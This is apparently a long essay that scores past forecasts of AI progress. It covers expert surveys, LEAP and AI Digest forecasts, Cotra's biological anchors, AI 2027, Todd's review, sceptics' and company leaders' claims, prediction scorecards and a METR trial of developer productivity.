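The survey's predictions of particular milestones are easier to check, though people disagree about how to read them. Alexander compared the 2016 forecasts with what had happened by 2023 and judged them "just right". Six milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and six later. The researchers had predicted that AI would write a good high school history essay in 2023 and play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2019. Alexander counts both predictions as exactly right.

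Planned Obsolescence agrees that the 2016 forecasts were reasonably well calibrated but points out that progress was slower than the researchers expected in games and robotics, and faster in language and programming. Alexander's even split of six early and six late milestones may therefore reflect two systematic errors that cancelled out. The survey would have misled someone deciding in 2016 whether to invest in robots or in language models.

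Some of the milestones counted as late are also doubtful, because the survey asked when a task would be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could build the system within a year if it chose to. Researchers expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020, but it had not done so by 2023. That may be only because no leading laboratory chose to build such a system.

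According to both Alexander and Planned Obsolescence, the 2022 forecasts were bad. Nine of the 32 milestones had arrived by 2023, all ahead of the median forecast, but the earliest median was 2024, so no milestone could yet have been late. Researchers also gave dates by which each milestone had only a 10% chance of arriving, and these are a better test. If the researchers were well calibrated, about three of the 32 milestones should ever arrive before those dates, but eight already had.

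Three of the nine milestones had been reached before the survey began. An AI called Pluribus beat champion poker players in 2019, yet the researchers surveyed in 2022 expected that milestone in 2027. They may not have known about the result, or they may have wanted to see a program win the actual tournament. ChatGPT is a cleaner test of their forecasts because it came out after the survey closed, less than four months later. Alexander's judges ruled that it met five more milestones, including giving good answers to questions that have no definite correct answer. The researchers had expected these to take between four and ten years.

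Alexander suggests that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds suitable for an easy or a hard problem, whatever the current year. If a problem sounds six years away, they answer 2022 when asked in 2016 and 2028 when asked in 2022. The median postponement between the two surveys was three years, halfway between the six years expected if respondents did only this and the zero expected if they had fixed dates in mind. On this account, the researchers surveyed in 2016 were partly lucky, because AI happened to solve the medium-hard problems on the schedule that sounded reasonable then.

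Planned Obsolescence also cites individual experts who said afterwards that progress had surprised them. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that systems like ChatGPT had surprised him and many others. Such statements agree with the 2022 survey, but they are weaker evidence than forecasts recorded in advance, because researchers who expected the progress had less reason to comment.

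### A maths problem expected in 2054

The fourth round took place in December 2024 with 1,580 researchers, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054.

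On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of a Millennium Prize Problem, according to Chivers's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) describes about 10,000 AI agents working for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as subject experts. By one estimate, the computing and electricity cost at least $10 million.

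The median was wrong by about 28 years, but how surprising that is depends on how much probability the researchers gave to early dates. A forecaster who gave a solution an even chance by 2054, and the same chance each year if it had not already come, would have given it about a 4% chance by September 2026. That result alone could be bad luck for a well-calibrated group, but it followed the early milestones of 2022 and the Olympiad medal of 2025. The estimate was also exactly 30 years after the survey, which fits an old joke, repeated by Alexander, that forecasts of transformative AI are always about 30 years away.

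In 2016, researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066. In 2022 they moved that forecast up to 2037, even though they pushed most other milestones later. They had noticed that mathematics was advancing faster than they expected, but their revisions were still much too small.

### LEAP forecasts that have come due

LEAP's panelists, who began forecasting in 2025, had the benefit of all the earlier surprises. Several of their early forecasts nevertheless proved too low.

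| Question | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Mostly below 32% at the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
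| METR's 80% time horizon | About 3 hours at the end of 2026 | Just over 3 hours by May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% at the end of 2025 (most panelists) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Most of the outcomes come from Todd, who was on the panel and made the 32% forecast for FrontierMath. He concludes that nearly every group underestimated AI, some by more than others.

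GPT-5.2's result on LiveCodeBench Pro was less dramatic than it sounds. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that OpenAI's model had reached in weeks the score that the median expert expected in five years. A reader replied that the test set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast of 14% for 2026 amounts to about two problems, so it was about three problems too low. The institute will resolve the question at 33% or higher, so the experts did underestimate the score, but the exact size of the miss is unclear because Todd gives a higher score for the end of 2025, 53%, and the problems on the site change over time.

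Counting early results also makes forecasters look too cautious. If AI passes a forecast for the end-of-2026 record in July, that forecast is already known to be too low, but nobody can show that a forecast was too high until the year ends. A list made in October will therefore include the underestimates but miss some of the overestimates. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue across the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. Forecasts for the end of 2025 do not have this problem. Those for AI-assisted work were too low by 1.7 percentage points, and the top FrontierMath score had already passed what most panelists expected for the end of 2026.

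Panelists underestimated some developments, but according to Todd, most of them correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

Todd gives two reasons for his own low forecasts, which may also apply to other panelists. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Early in a benchmark's life, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects another two points after the first rise will be far too low.

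### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Respondents to a survey by AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI progress, came much closer. The survey asked people to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that 421 people responded between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Most found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes the respondents as mostly junior people with some experience in AI. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. They resemble the AI safety community more than the LEAP experts or the ESPAI respondents do.

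| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
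| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and those for SWE-Bench Verified and OSWorld were fairly close. But the FrontierMath median was accurate partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the record score on the benchmark rose from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the final result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% too high, so the errors largely cancelled out in the overall median.

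OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores do not measure quite the same thing. The RE-Bench result comes from one Google model on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and stronger models might have done better.

Among the benchmarks, the forecasts for Cybench were the most clearly wrong. Some respondents had called the test hard without extrapolating from the trend in past scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at breaking into computers attracts scrutiny. They misjudged both the technology and the companies' behaviour.

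The survey misled respondents by giving them an outdated starting figure for revenue. The figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $6.4 billion a year. The median forecast of $16 billion implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from $6.4 billion would give about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains perhaps 40% of the shortfall in the forecast. The rest is because revenue grew faster than respondents expected, nearly fivefold in a year.

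The forecast of public concern about AI was three times the actual figure. Some respondents expected job losses and safety fears to make AI a leading public issue within the year. The question measured only what people named as the country's most important problem, so it would not have counted someone who thought AI was moving too fast but named inflation or immigration first. Still, people absorbed in AI appear to have overestimated how much others were thinking about it.

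Respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 65% for models acting autonomously. All three ratings rose, which gives an average Brier score of 0.26, about what someone would get by always answering 50%. A company's ratings of its own models are an unreliable measure of danger, but respondents were asked to predict those ratings.

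Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of the ranges did contain it, almost exactly what perfect calibration would produce. The share was 58% for revenue and 73% for public concern. Only 111 to 149 people gave usable ranges for each question, and they were probably the keener respondents. Because they all answered the same few questions, one unexpected result could have made most of the ranges for that question miss.

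### Why this survey did better

The short time span may help explain why AI Digest's respondents did well on benchmarks. They looked about one year ahead, while XPT participants had to look almost three years ahead to the 2025 Olympiad. But other short-range forecasts were wrong, including those of the superforecasters of 2021, who missed the next year's MATH score by 37 points, and the researchers who thought ChatGPT's abilities were years away when it was about to appear. AI Digest's respondents also did badly on revenue over the same twelve months.

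Forecast accuracy depended partly on how recent the respondents' information was. The survey supplied current scores, which AI Digest later updated to include o3. Respondents who answered after o3's release missed the FrontierMath result by less than those who answered before it. By contrast, an old starting figure lowered the revenue forecasts. Epoch AI suggests that respondents also had poorer data for extrapolating real-world effects than benchmark scores.

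FrontierMath allows a rough comparison of the participants. In the winter of 2024–25, the median AI Digest respondent predicted a score of 40% for the end of 2025. LEAP panelists made their forecasts at least six months later, with more recent information, yet most predicted less than 32% for the end of 2026. So the kind of person who reads AI Digest's newsletter probably did have more accurate expectations about this benchmark. The background figures may account for part of the difference. AI Digest quoted OpenAI's own result for o3, about 24%, while o3's best score in Epoch AI's tests was closer to 19%.

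Those readers may have been more accurate because they followed AI closely, or because they were more optimistic about its progress and progress happened to be fast. Within the survey, optimism about AGI made little difference to accuracy. Epoch AI compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The first group averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions and the second +0.059, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.39). Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2.

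A few people with very short timelines did rank near the top. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, among 413 forecasters, staff members Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than most respondents expected, and on public concern, where it was slower. Their worst benchmark forecasts, Vollmer's for SWE-Bench Verified and Larsen's and Kokotajlo's for RE-Bench, were too high. The list includes only staff who agreed to be named, so it may overstate how well the staff did as a group.

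Respondents who gave later dates for HLMI were just as accurate on benchmarks as the others, so the group's accuracy does little to support its median date of 2030. The AI Futures Project remarks that, taken naively, this accuracy would suggest that HLMI is on track for that date. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and disagree about how much those scores indicate about replacing human workers. The survey also provides little information about people who think AGI is 50 years away, because 90% of its respondents expected HLMI by 2040.

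## Published forecasts by EA writers, sceptics and company leaders, scored

Writers and company leaders choose their own claims and often leave out the deadline or the probability. Their records therefore take more interpretation than those from forecasting contests, where the organisers choose the questions and set the deadlines. The easiest to examine are two long forecasts from the EA and AI safety world whose authors explained their reasoning.

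### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone could first afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her report became known as "biological anchors" because it used brains and evolution as reference points for the computation such a system would need. The method, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains for general readers, runs roughly like this:

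1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does.
2. Estimate how much it would take to train a neural network of that capacity with 2020 methods.
3. Lower that requirement each year, as researchers find more efficient ways to train networks.
4. Estimate how much computation a developer could buy each year, given falling prices and rising budgets.
5. Find the year in which the amount available overtakes the amount required.

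The second step was the most speculative, so Cotra used several anchors. The largest was the computation that all animals' nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10^45 operations. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that she spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low. Her median date was around 2050.

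Nobody can score that date yet, but the inputs can be scored. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who checked a later version of the model against data from Epoch AI. The key quantity is effective computation, which is the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently training uses it. Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. She was nearly right about spending and chip prices. Most of the error came from efficiency, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% she expected.

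Small differences in the yearly growth of effective computation have large effects on the forecast date of AGI. Suppose AGI needs a trillion times the effective computation available in 2020, which is roughly the increase needed in the model.

| Yearly growth in effective computation | Years to grow a trillionfold |
| --- | --- |
| 3.6-fold, as Cotra expected | 22 |
| 8.3-fold, correcting only her efficiency figure | 13 |
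| 10.7-fold, as measured | 12 |

When Crox put the measured values into the later version of the model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

The efficiency figure came mainly from one study of image recognition programs. It found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress, because researchers can optimise for a narrow test more easily than for general ability. Later work found that efficiency improves much faster on hard problems than on easy ones, so even the unadjusted figure would have been far too low. Cotra had told readers that she had spent less time on this input than on the other main ones, and she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that many of the numbers were still in flux.

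Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, concludes that the method was good but one input made the forecast wrong. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disagrees, arguing that averaging several guesses helps only if each has some connection to reality, and that the evolution anchor, which mostly counts the nervous systems of tiny worms, has none. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that the date barely changes if only the most plausible anchor is kept. This answers the objection to the evolution anchor but doesn't show that the remaining anchor is sound. A reader quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* found another weakness. Cotra judged the algorithms of 2020 to be about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing other machines with organs, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. Those comparisons would have given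 much the same answer in 2000 or 2040.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's whole approach and expected AGI sooner. He thought that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, somebody would probably find a better one first. So far progress has come mostly from existing methods, as Cotra assumed, but it has been faster than she expected, which makes Yudkowsky's timing look closer.

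A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that if Cotra had used a higher efficiency figure, she would have adjusted something else to keep a reasonable-sounding date. Alexander replied that she had little freedom, because only one suitable study existed. The commenter pointed out that Cotra moved her own median to about 2040 in 2022 by changing other assumptions, so she did have some freedom. Outsiders cannot settle this. But the errors reviewers have found made AGI look too distant, the opposite of what people who dismissed the report as hype expected.

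The model's forecast was also overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, another AI safety researcher, noted that it treated uncertain inputs such as efficiency as fixed values, which made the range of dates too narrow.

Cotra's shorter-range forecasts have missed in both directions. In December 2024 she predicted scores on several benchmarks for the end of 2025, and nearly all her predictions were too high. She also predicted that the leading AI companies would have $17 billion in annualised revenue, but they had $30.5 billion. In January 2026 she expected METR's longest 50% time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that her software forecasts were much too conservative.

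She also named five things that AI probably wouldn't be able to do by the end of 2026, with about 80% confidence in each, so about one failure would be expected. One was to write a paper from scratch that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal would accept. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she says she thought this prediction had clearly failed, then found the case more ambiguous when she looked closely.

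### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, narrates the next few years month by month. A fictional company, OpenBrain, automates programming early in 2027, and its AI systems become superintelligent by the end of that year. The project also published a forecasting model, the source of the time horizon in the table below.

| Expected during 2026 | What happened |
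| --- | --- |
| Leading company has annualised revenue of $38 billion in September and $55 billion by the end of the year | About $65 billion in September |
| AI completes tasks that take people three working weeks, 80% of the time, by the end of the year | Just over 3 hours in METR's May measurement |
| AI makes research on AI software 1.9 times as fast by the end of the year | Well behind the predicted path by mid-year, on the authors' estimate |
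| China merges its AI projects into a national effort | No sign of it by mid-year |
| Leading company can keep out criminal hackers and disgruntled employees | Not yet, in the authors' view |

Todd compared the scenario's revenue figures with the revenue of the leading company, Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue was 71% above the scenario's figure for September and had already passed the figure for December.

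*AI 2027*'s authors express such results as a fraction of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario had a leading company reach a value of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI got there in October, after about six months, so on a simple reading its value rose at a third of the predicted pace. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a later review by the authors put it at 70–90%.

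Both figures depend on how the authors combine their predictions. In the first review, they averaged the results by category. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The later review left out some expired predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. In the scenario, the SWE-Bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85%, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. Leaving out this prediction may have made the later figure look better.

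The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction, while AI's contribution to research speed was only 17% of the predicted amount. This miss matters more than the others because the scenario depends on AI accelerating AI research to reach superintelligence in 2027. Revenue and data centre construction could match the scenario without bringing that acceleration any closer.

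Scoring every detail of AI 2027 would be unfair, though. Co-author Eli Lifland said on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, that the main developments were meant to be the most likely ones, but that the authors had to invent many details they considered unlikely, such as the exact goals an AI would develop (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). Even if ten independent details each had a 70% chance of coming true, all ten would come true only about 3% of the time.

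### The most likely year and the median

The title of *AI 2027* led many readers to think that its authors expected AGI in 2027. The authors considered 2027 roughly the most likely single year, which can be far from the median, the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving.

| Year AGI arrives | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Later or never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 5% | 18% | 14% | 10% | 8% | 45% |

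In this forecast, AGI is most likely to arrive in 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2030, and there is a 77% chance that 2027 will end without AGI. AGI forecasts are usually skewed this way because AGI can arrive only a little earlier than expected but may arrive many decades later.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the two best-known authors' medians over the years.

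| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

Several newspapers reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later, but they compared the earlier forecast's most likely year, 2027, with new medians. Some also attributed to him a date that came from Lifland's settings on the project's website. Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years later, and he and Lifland have since moved their medians slightly earlier.

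In a February 2024 forecast that is almost due, Kokotajlo gave AGI about a 50% chance of arriving within three years, so his Brier score will be about 0.25 either way. Lifland made a much larger error in the other direction. His median forecast moved 29 years earlier between 2021 and 2025, and he says he had assumed that people in AI safety were biased towards short timelines.

### The curve behind the date

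The main technical criticism of *AI 2027* concerns the model that produced its dates for a "superhuman coder". One version of the model extended METR's time horizon until it reached a level the authors thought sufficient. For ordinary exponential growth, the formula is

H = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

where H₀ is the starting horizon, t is the time elapsed and T is the time each doubling takes. The authors gave about 40% of their probability to this kind of growth and another 40% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before.

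Suppose the horizon starts at 15 minutes, the first doubling takes five months, and a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten working years, the level Lifland chose. That requires about 16 doublings. The superhuman coder arrives after almost seven years if every doubling takes five months, but after less than three and a half if each takes 10% less time than the last. With doubling times shrinking at that rate, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever happens in AI research.

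A computational physicist who examined the code in 2025 argued that the authors had too little evidence for this curve. He showed that several curves fitted the measurements about equally well but produced very different forecasts. He also found that the model allowed no uncertainty about the starting horizon, and that the published description did not always match the code. The authors corrected several mistakes and paid him $500, but still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections.

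Measurements in early 2026 fit the model better than they fit one of its graphs, which had shown the wrong trajectory. AI Futures Project found that the time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of the correct trajectory, but only 0.66 times the pace of the one shown. A new model replaced the old one in December 2025, and it is also sensitive to the shape of the curve. When a reader changed its settings to steady exponential growth, its forecast for full automation of coding moved to 2042.

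In 2026 the authors added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on company revenue. Kokotajlo found it striking that all three methods gave similar dates. But the authors chose the inputs for each method and acknowledge they may have favoured values that confirmed what they already believed.

### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

An October 2026 review by Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, has done the most to spread the view that nearly everyone underestimates AI. He judges that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

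His own misses were mostly underestimates. When he joined LEAP in August 2025, he forecast that the top score on FrontierMath would be 97% in 2030, but the top score had nearly reached that level by September 2026. He expected a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026, less than half the score he reports for a year earlier. He gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open mathematics problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. He did better on METR's 80% time horizon, forecasting 6 hours for the end of 2026 when most panelists said 3.

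Todd blames some of his low forecasts on thinking in percentage points instead of ratios. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings. If a score keeps doubling, a forecast that adds the same number of points each time will soon be far too low.

| Steps of progress | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
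| Two points gained each time | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 14% |
| Score doubles each time | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% | 32% | 64% | Impossible |
| Odds double each time | 2% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 25% | 40% | 57% |

A score can't keep doubling past 100%, so Todd's rule works only for low scores. The last row instead doubles the odds, which are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It starts out like the second row and then levels off as the score nears 100%.

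Progress on FrontierMath also sped up, so the logarithmic scale cannot fully explain the rise in scores. The record rose from about 24% to 41% during 2025, which roughly doubled the odds. Had the odds kept growing at that rate, the record would have been about 55% by September 2026, but it was 94%. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found an earlier acceleration across many benchmarks, with scores on its combined index growing almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Todd says he didn't put enough weight on further acceleration.

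His ranking warrants some caution because he chose which forecasts to include and belongs to the community he was scoring. Critics had accused him of repeating company hype in his 2025 article on AGI, so it suits him to find that he was too cautious. The groups also answered different questions, as superforecasters gave numbers for questions with set resolution rules, while company leaders mostly made remarks in interviews and speeches.

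Some forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were close or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts of AI Digest's respondents were mostly close, although the one for Cybench was 20 points too low. Cotra, who answered the same survey, overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark. It is fair to say that almost everyone underestimated progress in mathematics and growth in revenue, where the misses were large, but this is less true of the 2025 benchmark forecasts.

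### Sceptics

Sceptics have made fewer predictions that anyone can score, partly because they seldom attach a date to the claim that something won't work. One exception comes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted that AI would progress rapidly in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

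Marcus was wrong about this. He gave no probability, but the phrase implies a chance well below 30%. If he meant 5%, his Brier score is about 0.90, close to the worst possible. One remark, chosen by someone who disagrees with him, is weak evidence of his accuracy on other subjects. Todd's own 7% forecast for a major mathematical result would score 0.86, so he was almost as wrong about mathematics as Marcus.

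Ed Zitron, a writer who argues that AI is a financial bubble, claimed that language models "are not going to magically sprout new capabilities". An Astral Codex Ten reader replied that they already had, by going from predicting the next word to playing chess and writing code. The claim is hard to score because it has no deadline and people can disagree about whether, for example, solving harder mathematics problems is a new capability or more of an old one. If it is read as a forecast that the technology had peaked, it was wrong.

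His financial argument is separate, because AI companies could go bankrupt even while their products improve, as many internet companies did after 2000. Alexander guesses that a collapse in investment would delay AI by only a year or two, because Google and other rich companies would buy the data centres and hire the researchers. Other readers thought the delay could be longer, since a collapse would also stop companies from building new chip factories. Nothing that has happened so far shows who is right.

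### Company leaders

Company leaders have made bolder predictions, and some have clearly failed. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, predicted in early 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In January 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), he moved the date to that year. He had similarly predicted almost every year from 2015 that Teslas would drive themselves within about a year.

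| Who and when | Prediction | Result by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Disputed |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within 3–6 months, and nearly all within a year | Wrong for the industry as a whole |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027 | Open |
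| Amodei, January 2026 | AI does most of software engineers' work within 6–12 months | Open until January 2027 |
| Altman, 2025 | AGI probably arrives before January 2029 | Open |
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than all humans combined by 2030, with "100%" certainty | Open |

Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports three of the open predictions, and Zero Shot Press' *The Chorus of Warnings* reports the one about software engineers. *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025) adds that Altman and Musk both expected AI to do most laptop work as well as people do within four years, or by early 2029.

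Amodei's prediction about code was wrong by most readings, though he maintained that it was true inside Anthropic. Intelligibberish reports that about 30% of new code at Google and 20–30% at Microsoft came from AI. The figure at Anthropic was 70–80%, but this counted code people wrote with AI's help.

Anthropic has also said that it expects "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated this as a testable prediction and gave it about a 6% chance. Redwood is an AI safety group, which shows that people can expect AI to be dangerous without accepting the companies' dates.

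Todd suggests that when company leaders say six months, listeners should expect 6 to 18 months. In January 2025, Amodei's forecast of "2026 or 2027" was two to three years away, so tripling the longer wait would give him until about 2034. That range is wide enough that forecasters who think the industry exaggerates badly could accept it.

Company leaders may be sincere in their optimism but unrepresentative. Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, told Fortune (2025) that people who think current methods are very powerful are more likely to join the companies using them. Readers commenting on Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030* disputed whether company forecasts count as evidence. One compared them with car makers' predictions about future cars, which come from people with expert knowledge and a reason to exaggerate. Another would rather ask the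 technicians, preferably off the record.

### How scorecards mislead

Websites that score AI predictions tend to choose memorable ones. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. Five had been settled by September 2026, and only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the failures were predictions for 2025 by Musk, Altman and Amodei. The fourth was by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years.

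The resulting 20% does not show that AI predictions are usually hype, because loud predictions are more extreme than ordinary ones and so fail more often. Even if the five had been a random sample, one success in five would be compatible with a true success rate of anything from about 1% to 72%. Someone could instead collect sceptics' remarks about mathematics and make a scorecard on which nearly every failure was an underestimate.

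Vague wording lets two graders reach opposite verdicts on almost the same claim. The Ledger marks Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as missed. *AI 2027* said that AI systems would function "more like employees" in 2025, and the AI Futures Project rated this fairly accurate, citing the rapid growth of Anthropic's coding agent. Agents did a lot of programming in 2025 but didn't replace many programmers, so the verdict depends on whether joining the workforce means doing some of the work or holding a job.

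Scoring rules can also favour sceptics over optimists. Inhumain's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) marks a forecaster wrong if a predicted event fails to happen by its deadline. But if a forecaster said an event would not happen and it did, the site generally does not penalise this "cautious underestimate" unless the forecaster was clearly wrong about the direction.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of AI research and business, avoids some of these problems. Each year its authors publish about ten predictions for the next twelve months, each with a named event, a threshold and a deadline. A year later they grade every prediction as originally worded and publish their reasons. According to the State of AI Report (2026), 33 of its 69 graded predictions came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for those partly right.

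Half credit for partly correct predictions affects the latest results most. Of the ten predictions made in 2025, two came true and five were partly right, so the success rate was 20% without half credit and 45% with it. The authors grade their own predictions and advise readers to be suspicious of the partial verdicts.

They erred in both directions. In 2023 they predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but this happened too late to count. They also predicted that investment in humanoid robots would fade, and it didn't. On predictions from 2018 to 2024, they scored 75% on what companies would do with AI and 63% on research, but only 38% on each of investment and geopolitics. We can't tell from their record whether they are well calibrated, because a 48% success rate would be impressive if they had given each prediction a 20% chance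 and poor if they had given each a 90% chance.

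## Tests of whether capability claims hold in practice

Many people take a high benchmark score as proof that AI can do the matching job, while others take a well-known failure as proof that AI can't do the task at all. Both beliefs are about the present, so researchers can test them without waiting for a predicted date to pass. Since 2025 they have timed programmers, graded AI on office work, set it puzzles and given it unsolved problems in mathematics, and the results contradict both beliefs.

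### Programmers who felt faster

Programming benchmark scores rose quickly in early 2025, which made it plausible that AI was already saving programmers time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial for METR. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or prohibit AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

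| | Change in time with AI | A task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' forecast before the trial | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers finished the trial believing that AI had saved them about 12 minutes an hour, but it had slowed them down by about 11 minutes an hour. Their estimate was barely more accurate than their forecast before the trial. This systematic error casts doubt on surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

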